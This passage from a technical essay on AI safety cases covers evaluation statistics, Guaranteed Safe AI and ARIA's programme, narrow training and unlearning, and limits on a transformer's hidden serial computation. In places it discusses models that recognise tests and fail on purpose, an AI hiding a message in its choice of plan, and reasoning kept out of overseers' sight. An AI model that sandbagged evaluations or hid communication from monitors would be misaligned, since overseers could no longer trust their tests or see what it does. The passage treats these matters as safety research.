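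The evidence in these arguments typically comes from tests. Balesni and colleagues mention in a footnote that an inability argument could in theory use an understanding of the system instead, and a structural limit would be one way to do that. But an inability argument in Clymer and colleagues' sense has to hold even if the developers publish the weights and remove all restrictions, so not every structural limit would count. A missing network connection wouldn't, because anyone who has the weights can add one. The weather model's limit would mostly survive publication, since teaching the model to write code would probably cost about as much as training a new one.

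*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has a separate category, control arguments, for limits that depend on restrictions. In its example, the developers admit that the system has capabilities that could cause serious harm but argue that it can't use them, partly on the assumption that nobody will steal the weights. The paper's other category, intrinsic arguments, is less satisfactory because it includes both systems that can't cause serious harm however anyone modifies them and systems that have learned to refuse. These need different evidence, since a better prompt may get past a refusal.

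### How little 300 failures prove

Suppose testers ask the translation service for malicious code 300 times and never get a program that works. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which 300 failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^{300} = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099.$$

The true success rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. At that rate, 10,000 requests would produce about 100 working programs. The upper limit falls only in inverse proportion to the number of trials, so lowering it to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no successes.

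Even 1% is too optimistic if the trials aren't independent. Suppose the testers ran each of 30 tasks ten times, and the service either always succeeds or always fails at a given task. They then have only 30 independent results, and the service might be able to do as many as 9.5% of such tasks.

The calculation also covers only the elicitation method the testers used. For example, another 300 failures on the official ARC-AGI-3 harness would have given no indication of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do with two settings changed.

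Models that suspect a test make the evidence weaker still. Suppose a model recognises a test with probability $r$ and then fails on purpose. Its success rate in tests is $(1-r)p$, so 300 failures show only that

$$p \le \frac{0.0099}{1-r}.$$

If the model recognises nine tests out of ten, the upper limit on $p$ rises from 1% to about 10%. If it recognises all of them, the failures provide no evidence. Fine-tuning on the task helps because it rewards the model for succeeding, but developers then have to show that the fine-tuning worked.

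A limit based on absent information doesn't have this problem, because it holds whether or not the system performs at its best. Testers of the weather model would do better to search the training records for stray text and check what the receiving software does with an unusual grid than to ask the model for malicious code 300 times, which would teach them little.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The strongest evidence that a limit holds is a mathematical proof. In formal verification, engineers describe a program and a required property in a precise language, and a computer checks every step of a proof that the program has that property. The proof covers every case the description allows, including cases that nobody tested.

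In 2024 David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, a way to extend this to the effects of advanced AI. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then uses the world model to check each output against the specification. For example, an AI that manages an electricity grid would send its plan to the verifier, and the plan would take effect only with a proof that no power line would overload.

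The world model doesn't have to be exact. Nora Ammann explains why in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. Let $B$ be the set of everything that could really happen and $M$ the set of everything that the model allows. If

$$B \subseteq M$$

and every course of events in $M$ is safe, then so is every course of events in $B$. A model that says only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be good enough, even though it doesn't predict the temperature. The price of this caution is that the verifier will reject some plans that would have been safe. The guarantee can also be a probability, such as a proof that the chance of overheating is at most 1%.

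Proofs about the distant future are harder, so Ammann suggests pairing the advanced AI with a simple backup controller. The verifier then only has to show that, a couple of steps from now, the backup could still bring the system to safety. If it can't show this, the backup takes over. Monitors can also compare events with the world model's predictions and switch control to the backup when the two diverge.

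The verifier limits what the whole system can do, assuming nothing gets out by another route, but the AI inside is as capable as before. The AI could still hide a message in its choice among several acceptable plans. To prevent this, Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the plan is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that plan or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) runs a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, based on these ideas. It began in mid-2024 and originally aimed to show frontier AI working under mathematical guarantees in business and safety-critical settings. ARIA has since cancelled the part that would have developed specialised AI for this work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained that ordinary frontier models would probably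 soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the cancelled part to software tools for writing and checking proofs.

ARIA later dropped a planned call for projects on physical systems. The programme, directed by Ammann, is now spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, according to its website, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In the revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that AI had advanced faster than expected and that an early international agreement to put powerful AI behind verifiers had become less likely. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027.

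The programme now mainly uses AI to prove that other software is secure, although some of the new work is about containing AI agents. ARIA (2026) describes the goal as proof that a system's behaviour stays within its specification. Good evidence supports this narrower aim. In an earlier American military research programme, formally verified software, including the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system), withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter. No comparable demonstration exists for an AI whose effects depend on people and the open internet.

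### The specification and the world model

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification to show that the software of the Perseverance Mars lander was free of certain internal faults, but nobody proved that it would land. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of the risk. Hatfield-Dodds argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that Guaranteed Safe AI only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality.

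A safe overestimate is enough for an upper bound, so Dickson sometimes asks for more precision than a limit needs. To predict exactly how a new virus would affect someone, researchers might well have to simulate a whole human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Ammann suggests checking whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and rejecting the virus if so. This would also reject some useful gene therapies. Ammann admits that the full scheme is beyond current abilities, but it is still a much smaller problem than simulating a body.

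The objection has more force when a system deals with the open internet or with people. A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of a programmer who can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. To prove that the program never triggers an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet, the programmer would need a description of every such server and everything that could go wrong with it.

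People are harder to describe than servers, and a reader in the discussion of *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound overestimate of human psychology. Ammann says the approach suits well-understood domains such as electricity grids and supply chains but isn't promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. The same applies to the translation service, whose output is also natural language.

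### What AI theorem provers change

Steve Omohundro, a researcher who advocates provably safe systems, replied to Dickson in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that several experts expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026. He predicted that this would "open the floodgates" of safety applications. In the reply to critics, Ammann reported that AI's success rate on miniF2F, a set of mathematics problems written for proof checkers, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. By May 2026, Ammann's revised plan for ARIA was to have fleets of AI agents produce formally verified work faster and on a larger scale than ever before.

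This progress weakens one old objection to formal verification, that proofs take too much skilled labour for anything but small, critical programs. AI can do a growing share of the proof writing, and computers can check the result. ARIA was counting on this trend when it decided not to fund specialised proof-writing AI.

The objection about specifications is almost as strong as before. People can know what the long proof of Fermat's Last Theorem establishes without reading it, because the theorem takes only a line or two to state and mathematicians agree on what it means. But nobody has a similar formal statement of "this service does no harm". Ammann makes much the same point in the revised plan, writing that as proof search and checking scale up, people have to trust the specifications and assumptions, and so have to examine those most carefully.

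A better prover can make a bad specification more dangerous, because any statement can be proved from contradictory assumptions. Suppose a world model of a chemical plant mistakenly includes the assumptions that a valve is always shut and that it opens at noon. An AI could use the contradiction to prove that the plant is safe, and the proof checker would accept the proof. A specification can also be too easy to satisfy. For example, a translation service that never returns any text meets the requirement that it never returns harmful text. AI can help people find such mistakes by generating counterexamples and surprising consequences, as Ammann recommends, but someone still has to notice that a consequence is wrong.

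If a general model can write malicious code, there is no valid proof that it can't. The owner of the translation service could instead prove exact properties of the ordinary software around the model, such as that it never opens a network connection or never returns more than twice as many characters as it received. Such proofs should become easier to produce as AI provers improve. But malicious code can be short enough to pass a length limit, so to keep it out of the translations by design, the owner would need a model that never learned to write it.

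## Building a narrow specialist

Developers can build a model that can translate but not program in three ways. They can train it only on translations, train it on broad text with the code removed, or start with a general model and remove every ability except translation. Each method could support a limit on what the service can do, but any programming knowledge left in the model weakens that limit.

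Researchers use a relearning test to check whether a narrowed model lacks a skill. They train it further on the missing subject and measure how much text it needs to catch up with a model that was not narrowed. A model that lacks the skill should learn it about as slowly as one that never saw the subject. If it learns much faster, part of the skill was still in its weights.

### Training on narrow data from the start

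A model trained only on translated documents is the easiest specialist to reason about because its designer can search all its training data. Drexler expects such a system to lack abilities far from its task, but it may also lack the ability its designer wants.

*On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) studied this problem with an artificial task called compositional multitask sparse parity. The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. In the main experiment, a small network receives 64 task bits and four control bits. Each control bit stands for a different set of four task bits, which the network has to discover. The right answer is the parity of the corresponding four task bits when only one control bit is on, and the parity of all 16 when all four are on.

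They trained 40 networks on an equal mixture of the four simple tasks and the composite one. Within two billion examples, 27 of the 40 learned the composite task, usually in the first 200 million. They also trained 40 networks on the composite task alone. None of these learned it within two billion examples, even though they saw five times as many composite examples as the networks trained on the mixture.

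Parity is hard to learn because it gives no credit for being partly right. Someone who knows 15 of the 16 relevant bits can still only guess the answer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 bits out of 64, and a network that has found most of the right ones gets no sign that it is close. There are only 635,376 ways to choose four bits, so the simple tasks are within reach. Once a network can compute the four small parities $p_1$ to $p_4$, the composite answer is

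$$p_1 \oplus p_2 \oplus p_3 \oplus p_4,$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network then has to learn a parity of four values instead of 16. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the small parities and the second combines them.

Networks with one hidden layer have no second layer to do the combining. They learned more slowly, and 19 of 40 succeeded. This fits the explanation, but 19 is far more than none, so the simple tasks must also help in some other way.

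Michaud and colleagues call the task fairly contrived and say it is unclear to what extent real tasks show such strong effects. They point out that a self-driving car doesn't need training on a broad collection of text. Parity is also close to a worst case, since most real skills reward partial success. For example, a translation model that has learned half the vocabulary makes fewer mistakes than one that has learned none.

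The networks needed only four simpler tasks, far less than the whole web, so even taken at face value, the result doesn't mean that a specialist has to learn everything. A designer can deliberately add simpler material, such as dictionary entries and short sentences for a translation model, and list what it teaches among the system's stated capabilities.

Training a model on narrow data may also fail to limit its capabilities because the model can transfer what it learned from related material. *Introducing talkie* describes a language model with 13 billion weights whose training text all dates from before 1931, decades before the programming language Python existed. Its developers tested such models on short Python problems, with other Python functions in the prompt as examples, and counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts was correct. In one success, the prompt included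 a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. The model wrote the decoder by producing essentially the same function with a plus sign changed to a minus.

Changing one sign is much simpler than writing malicious code. Still, a designer can't infer a success rate of zero from a subject's absence from the training data, at least if users can put examples in the prompt. The owner of a translation service trained only on translations could make a fairly strong claim about documents that contain no code. The owner would need separate tests for documents that contain programming lessons followed by a request for a program. The owner would also have to search the training set for translated software manuals, which contain code.

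### Removing material from broad training data

Broad knowledge helps a translation model, so the owner may prefer to train on ordinary web text and remove only the code. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this approach on areas of biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens.

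Their filter first checked each document against a list of keywords. About 92% of documents contained too few keywords to be flagged and went straight into the training set. The stricter version of the filter discarded the rest. A milder version, which they used only in the last phase of training, passed the flagged documents to a small classifier, and this roughly halved the share discarded. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

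It is hard to tell whether a model is ignorant of a subject. On the standard four-choice test of this knowledge, always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also tested the models on a version where they rate each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They showed no noticeable loss in general knowledge or common sense.

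The filtered models substantially resisted relearning the missing knowledge through 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had lacked. Safeguards that developers add to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps. One such safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its processing of a subject. It quickly stopped working even when the further training used ordinary Wikipedia text, which did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

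But 300 million tokens is only about 1/1,800 of the original training, and each attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The experiment is therefore evidence that the limit holds under light retraining, but not that it would hold against a well-funded group with the same weights.

Filtering gave little protection when the prompt contained the missing knowledge. The researchers had a language model write 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the summary and easy with it. The filtered models answered well when given the summary. Circuit breaking made them worse at using it, so the two safeguards complement each other. No combination of safeguards withstood further training together with a prompt that contained the missing knowledge.

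How much this matters depends on who has the missing text. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. This is more reassuring for facts a person can use directly than for material that takes expertise to apply.

Filters that judge whole documents also miss small amounts of unwanted text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases scattered through English documents. A document filter would have to throw out a lot of useful English to remove those phrases. Rathi and Radford instead removed individual tokens related to medicine, a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights.

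With token filtering, the largest model did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model could have done with less than a 7,000th of the training computation. Filtering whole documents gave a factor of only about 30. Models trained on filtered data scored around chance on two medical exams, and one answered a question by describing bone cysts as a type of bacteria. Even a small increase in the share of mislabelled tokens made filtering much less effective. A more aggressive filter could make up for poor labels, but it also removed more of what the model was supposed to learn.

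The factor of 7,000 measures how little the model had learned about medicine, not how hard it would be to teach it the subject. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured that difficulty in models of up to about a billion weights. At the largest size, a model trained on filtered data needed only 100,000 tokens of medical text to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model.

They then added active suppression. After every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step in the opposite direction on medical documents, which lowered the probability the model assigned to those documents. This raised the amount of text needed to 2.09 million tokens. The advantage over plain filtering grew with model size, from about 3 times in the smallest model to 20 times in the largest. But every method they tested eventually failed, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's original training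 data.

Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of medical articles, while O'Brien and colleagues, in *Deep Ignorance*, counted correct answers to questions. This difference may explain why Glarou and Jaggi's figures seem to contradict the resistance to 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*. A model may pick up the vocabulary and phrasing of a journal article long before it learns enough facts to pass an exam.

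For the translation service, the equivalent of GPT-2's French would be scraps of code in manuals, emails and forum posts. A token filter would catch more of them than a document filter. The owner could then claim that the model learned very little programming and support the claim with a relearning test. But if a customer's document explained how to program, the service might still be able to use the explanation.

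### Cutting down a general model

Training from scratch is expensive, and strong general models already exist. Developers can make one narrower through pruning, unlearning or distillation. Pruning deletes parts of the network. Unlearning changes the weights to suppress a skill. Distillation trains a new network, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher.

Pruning would be simple if every skill had its own neurons, the small units that make up a network's layers. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two unrelated families of parity tasks and then tried to keep one composite skill while deleting the other. They gave each neuron $g$ the score

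$$s_g = \left|\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta) - L(\theta_{-g})\big]\right|,$$

where $L(\theta)$ is the network's error on the skill they wanted to keep and $L(\theta_{-g})$ is its error with the neuron switched off. They deleted the neurons with the lowest scores first and then retrained the network briefly.

The skills were often entangled. Even when the researchers pruned as much as they could while keeping the wanted skill recoverable, a little training on the unwanted skill often restored part of it. The amount of entanglement varied greatly with the random seed used for training. A designer who relied on pruning would therefore have to test each network rather than deduce the result from the method.

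A different kind of training before pruning worked much better. The researchers trained the network further on the wanted skill alone, and added to its error a penalty proportional to

$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}.$$

The inner sum covers all the weights attached to one neuron. This penalty, known as the group lasso, pushes the network to shut down whole neurons instead of slightly shrinking many weights. Neurons that serve only the unwanted skill therefore tend towards zero, as Drexler's argument about wasted resources would predict. After 10,000 steps, the researchers could prune more heavily, and they couldn't recover the unwanted skill at any level of pruning. But the network was very small.

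They then compared pruning with other ways of making a small specialist. For recognising handwritten even digits, pruning a general network took fewer examples than distillation or training from scratch, and it worked at smaller sizes. For predicting Python code, they pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, and then retrained it. At a given size, this again took less data to reach a given error than distillation or training from scratch, though they call the finding tentative. Simple pruning followed by retraining also seemed more efficient than the group lasso on this task.

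After moderate retraining, the pruned models performed about the same whether the researchers had deleted the neurons that scored as least relevant to Python or neurons chosen at random. If the model had a separate set of Python neurons, the researchers didn't find it using these scores. They also acknowledge that they didn't test what else the pruned models could do. The experiments with language models are therefore evidence that pruning is an efficient way to make good specialists, but not that the specialists have lost their other skills.

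Unlearning has a similar weakness, and testing a model's outputs can't reveal it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When trained further on Korean, the bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A fresh network trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model.

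So a model can appear to have no Korean and still hold most of what it needs to recover it. Lee and colleagues also found a remedy, which is to suppress the skill by ordinary unlearning and then distil the result into a fresh network. The student learns the behaviour that the teacher still shows, but doesn't receive the weights in which the suppressed skill survives. To save computation, the student can start from a damaged copy of the teacher,

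$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{teacher}} + \alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is a set of random weights, $\beta$ sets their size and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old network the noise replaces. A larger $\alpha$ makes the removal more robust, but the student then takes longer to train. At its strongest setting, the method matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computation. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the data.

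The student can be only as good as its teacher. In tests that aimed to remove multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, one unlearning method left a teacher that got just 62% of the addition and subtraction right. Distilling that teacher worked less well than distilling one that had kept more of its skill at addition and subtraction.

Leftover skill has already shown up in a translation service. According to The Decoder's *The new Gemini based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*, Google moved its translator to general Gemini models in late 2025, and users found that it would sometimes answer a question instead of translating it. The service's owner could use distillation to avoid inheriting such skills. A general model would translate a large collection of documents that contain no code, and a new network would learn from the translations. The service would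 never use the general model's weights, so the owner would have to check only the documents and their translations. This would limit the new network's skills about as strongly as training on narrow data from the start.

### Confining a skill to removable weights

Filtering depends on good labels, and unlearning starts after the skill has spread through the network. *Gradient Routing* (2024) introduced a way to control where a network stores a skill during training. In ordinary training, each piece of text produces a gradient, a list of small adjustments to the network's weights. Gradient routing applies the adjustments from chosen text only to chosen parts of the network, which developers can later delete.

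In one experiment, the researchers routed only the token "California" to a single position in the model's internal signals, but related tokens ended up using the same position. This is useful to someone who wants to remove a subject but can't label every sentence about it.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, improved the method and tested it on a model with 64 million weights that learned from children's stories in English and Spanish. They reserved a small share of the weights in every layer for Spanish. Text labelled as Spanish adjusted only the reserved weights. They switched those weights off for text labelled as English, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. Unlabelled text trained the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

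In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was unlabelled, so a filter using the same labels would have left all of it in the training data. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. The share that leaked into the rest of the network fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights. A larger test on Wikipedia aimed to remove biology, and the method needed about 5% more computation.

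Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to four subjects at once: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They added a small module for each subject to every layer. A single training run then lets a developer produce a model with any combination of the four modules. In models with 50 million to 5 billion weights, deleting a module had about the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data.

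They measured how much a model still knew about the subject by finding the point in an ordinary model's training at which that model predicted text on the subject equally well. With half of the labels missing, that point was 60% of the way through training for their method and 85% for filtering, so their method removed more. A model at 60% is still far from ignorant of the subject, though part of that figure reflects general knowledge of language, which helps in predicting any text. Their relearning test used only about half a million tokens, which they describe as modelling a limited adversary.

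With this method, the owner of the translation service could route all code into one module, delete that module before release and keep the full model for the company's own programmers. How well this limits the released model would depend on how cleanly translation and programming separate. Roland and colleagues warn that separation may be impossible where wanted and unwanted skills overlap. For example, following precise instructions step by step is useful for both legal translation and programming, so some of the ability to program would probably stay in the shared part of the network.

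### When narrow training gives an upper limit

In two of the relearning tests, the researchers compared the narrowed models with RMU, a common unlearning method that pushes a model's internal signals about a subject in a random direction. They reported how much text it took to undo each method completely.

| Test | Method | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues: biology, 254 million weights | RMU | 13 million |
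| | Filtering out biology articles | 85 million |
| | Filtering out related subjects too | 92 million |
| | Removable weights | 92 million |
| Glarou and Jaggi: medicine, about 1 billion weights | Document filtering | 0.10 million |
| | Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| | Token filtering | 0.23 million |
| | Document filtering with suppression | 2.09 million |

Filtering lasted about 850 times as long under retraining in the biology test as in the medical one. The models, subjects and training settings all differed, and a single step of retraining in the biology test used 260,000 tokens, more than it took to undo document filtering in the medical test. The claim that a limit "survives 50 million tokens of further training" therefore means little without a description of the attack. Comparisons within a test are more informative, especially with a model that was never trained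 on the subject.

If the owner keeps the weights private and lets nobody train the model, quick relearning is much less of a problem. Attackers can then use only the prompt, so testers should concentrate on what a prompt can supply. If the weights are public, the limit holds only up to some amount of further training, which in these experiments was always tiny compared with the original training.

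Narrow training gives the firmest upper limit on a skill that depends on many arbitrary facts, such as the vocabulary of Korean, because a model can't work them out and a short prompt can't hold them all. Most of the experiments removed subjects of this sort, such as a language, medicine or biology. Programming is harder to exclude because the basic rules of a simple programming language fit on a few pages, and a model can learn much of the necessary reasoning from mathematics or from careful instructions in ordinary language.

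Filtering may also work differently on larger models. None of the filtering experiments used a model with more than 6.9 billion weights. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a few more in the prompt.

Michaud and colleagues point out that strong specialists may not be possible at all. If a general model's abilities are a large collection of separate skills, developers should be able to transfer the ones they want and leave out the rest. But if those abilities come mostly from a single general method of solving problems, a specialist as good as a general model would need the same method, and narrow training would limit only the facts available to it.

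## Limiting the computation in each step

A strong model's abilities may come mostly from one general method of solving problems, but using that method takes computation. A designer can limit how much a model computes before it has to write something down. This limit applies to every subject, including those that nobody thought to remove from the training data.

### Why each token gets a fixed amount of serial work

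Almost all large language models are transformers, networks built as a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings information from earlier positions in the text to each position. A second step then transforms the result at each position separately, and the output goes to the next layer. A model with 60 layers therefore performs these two steps 60 times for each token, however hard the question is.

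A longer document takes more total computation, but the model does the extra work in parallel, so the number of rounds stays the same. Layer 10 can use what layer 9 computed at any earlier position, but nothing that layer 11 computed, even for the first word of the document. Results from a higher layer can reach a lower one only through the text the model writes, and each token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits.

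Suppose someone shuffles five cups by swapping two at a time, lists all 1,024 swaps in writing and asks where the first cup ended up. One person would follow the cup through the swaps in order. A large team could instead combine neighbouring swaps in pairs to get 512 rearrangements, then combine those in pairs, and so on, making 1,023 combinations in ten rounds. This reduces the serial work, which is the length of the longest chain of calculations where each needs the result of the one before, from 1,024 steps to ten. A transformer has to find a shortcut of this kind to answer within a single forward pass. If it can write before answering, it can note the cup's position after every swap.

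### What a transformer can't compute without writing

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length $n$ of the input. Results about transformers mainly use three classes:

- $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits of some fixed depth can solve, however long the input. The circuits may use AND, OR and NOT gates, and majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. The number of gates may grow only polynomially, or no faster than some fixed power of $n$.
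- $\mathsf{L}$, or logarithmic space, contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to $\log n$, which is enough to keep track of a few positions in the input.
- $\mathsf{P}$ contains the problems that a computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps.

$\mathsf{TC}^0$ is contained in $\mathsf{L}$, which is contained in $\mathsf{P}$. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the set of problems a transformer can solve grows with the number of tokens it may write before answering.

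| Intermediate tokens | Upper limit on what the model can solve | What the tokens add |
|---|---|---|
| None | $\mathsf{TC}^0$ | |
| About $\log n$ | $\mathsf{L}$ | No known reasoning problem |
| About $n$ | Problems that take roughly $n^2$ time | Any task that needs a fixed number of internal states, such as following the cups |
| Any polynomial number | $\mathsf{P}$ | Everything in $\mathsf{P}$ |

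Later work tightened the bound in the second row. A model that writes only about $\log n$ tokens is still confined to $\mathsf{TC}^0$, according to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026).

The upper limits hold for every possible setting of the weights, so training cannot overcome them. The abilities in the last column are less certain in practice, because the proofs use a slightly idealised transformer and because training may never find the weights that solve a problem, even if they exist.

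Showing that a model can't follow the cups in one pass requires a further assumption. The theorem confines the model to $\mathsf{TC}^0$, but nobody has proved that the cup problem lies outside that class. The problem is among the hardest in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to $\log n$. It lies outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$ only if the two classes differ, as most theorists believe. Similarly, deciding whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets is beyond $\mathsf{L}$ only if $\mathsf{L}$ differs from $\mathsf{NL}$, a version of logarithmic space that allows lucky guesses. Solving systems of linear equations and inequalities is beyond $\mathsf{L}$ only if $\mathsf{L}$ differs from $\mathsf{P}$.

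These conjectures still stand, although a more famous one has been refuted. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem with no known fast solution, takes exponential time. OpenAI's AI disproved it in October 2026, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The conjectures about transformers concern whether very shallow circuits can solve problems that ordinary computers already solve quickly, so a faster method for 3-SAT doesn't settle them. In August, Kolaitis and Sengupta listed the question of whether $\mathsf{TC}^0$ equals $\mathsf{P}$ as open. Still, many earlier results had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so a designer who relies on one of these conjectures should state it among the assumptions behind the limit.

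The theorems have a bigger practical weakness, which is that they describe what happens as inputs grow without end. They imply that a given transformer fails on long enough shuffles but not how long those are. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that a transformer can solve both the cup problem and the route problem if its depth grows in proportion to $\log n$, which is very slowly. If each round of pairing up swaps takes $c$ layers, a model with $L$ layers can handle

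$$n = 2^{L/c}$$

swaps. With 60 layers and $c = 4$, that is 32,768 swaps, and eight more layers raise it to 131,072. The theorem is therefore compatible with a model that follows any shuffle a person would bother to write down.

### Opaque serial depth

A designer who wants a limit for a particular network needs a count of operations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get one by treating the network as a circuit in which each gate performs one simple operation on one or two numbers. The depth of the function $f_\theta$ that the network computes is

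$$\text{Depth}(f_\theta) = \min_{C}\; \max_{P \text{ in } C}\; \text{length}(P),$$

where $C$ ranges over circuits that compute the same function and $P$ over paths through a circuit. The number of gates may grow only polynomially with the number of weights. Without that restriction, a gigantic table with an entry for every possible input would count as a shallow circuit.

For opaque serial depth, they take the greatest depth between two points that people can read, such as tokens.

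They illustrate the count with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and replaces a negative result with zero.

| Part of the network | Multiplying | Adding | Replacing negatives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
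| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

Adding four numbers counts as two operations, because the circuit can add them in pairs and then add the two sums. The four neurons in a layer run in parallel, so they count only once. The depth is at most $2 + 4 + 3 = 9$. A shallower circuit might exist, and finding the shallowest one is generally too hard, but a designer who wants an upper limit can safely use an overestimate.

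The same method gives the following bound for Gemma 3 27B, the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family:

$$11{,}322 + 20\log_2 T,$$

where $T$ is the length of the text in tokens. The logarithm appears because attention adds up contributions from all $T$ positions, and adding $T$ numbers in pairs takes about $\log_2 T$ rounds. At the model's full context of $2^{17}$, or 131,072 tokens, the second term is 340, which gives the total of 11,662 mentioned earlier. Doubling the text adds only 20 operations.

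The calculation takes several hours by hand. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that does it in seconds from the code of an untrained network, but it overestimates the depth of Gemma 3 models by about 28%.

### Designs that hide their intermediate steps

The bound stays low because a standard transformer can feed its results back to its first layer only as text. Other designs can feed results back without writing them as text. In this table, $L$ is the number of layers, $D$ is the number of values that represent each position, and $K$ is the number of hidden reasoning steps.

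| Design | What passes from one step to the next | Depth, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Written tokens | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network | A hidden state, updated at every token | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Latent reasoning | The last layer's output, fed back as the next input | $KL(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Opaque memory | Stored numbers that last from one query to the next | No bound from $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

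Over 1,000 reasoning steps, a model with the depth of Gemma 3 27B can perform about 11.7 million operations in a row, whether it writes the steps down or keeps them hidden (latent reasoning). People can read 1,000 tokens along the way if the steps are written down, but with latent reasoning they see nothing until the end. A model whose memory stores numbers instead of notes can also continue hidden reasoning from one query to the next.

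Hidden steps can also accomplish more than the same number of written ones. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) compares them on calculations with many small dependent parts. Its construction for written reasoning handles the parts one at a time, while its construction for latent reasoning simultaneously handles every part that is ready. The cup problem would therefore take about 1,000 written steps but only about ten hidden ones, provided the network is large enough to work on hundreds of combinations together.

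Written reasoning is better than latent reasoning at estimating how many solutions a puzzle has when an exact count would take too long. This is because a model can draw samples by choosing tokens at random, while the latent reasoning in that analysis has no randomness. For ordinary yes-or-no problems, though, ruling out latent steps limits a model more than ruling out the same number of written ones.

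### Which intermediate states count as readable

Opaque serial depth depends heavily on what people can read. Google's DiffusionGemma, a text diffusion model, starts with a block of 256 random tokens and revises them all together in up to 48 rounds. Between rounds, it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a list of numbers that blends the remaining candidate tokens.

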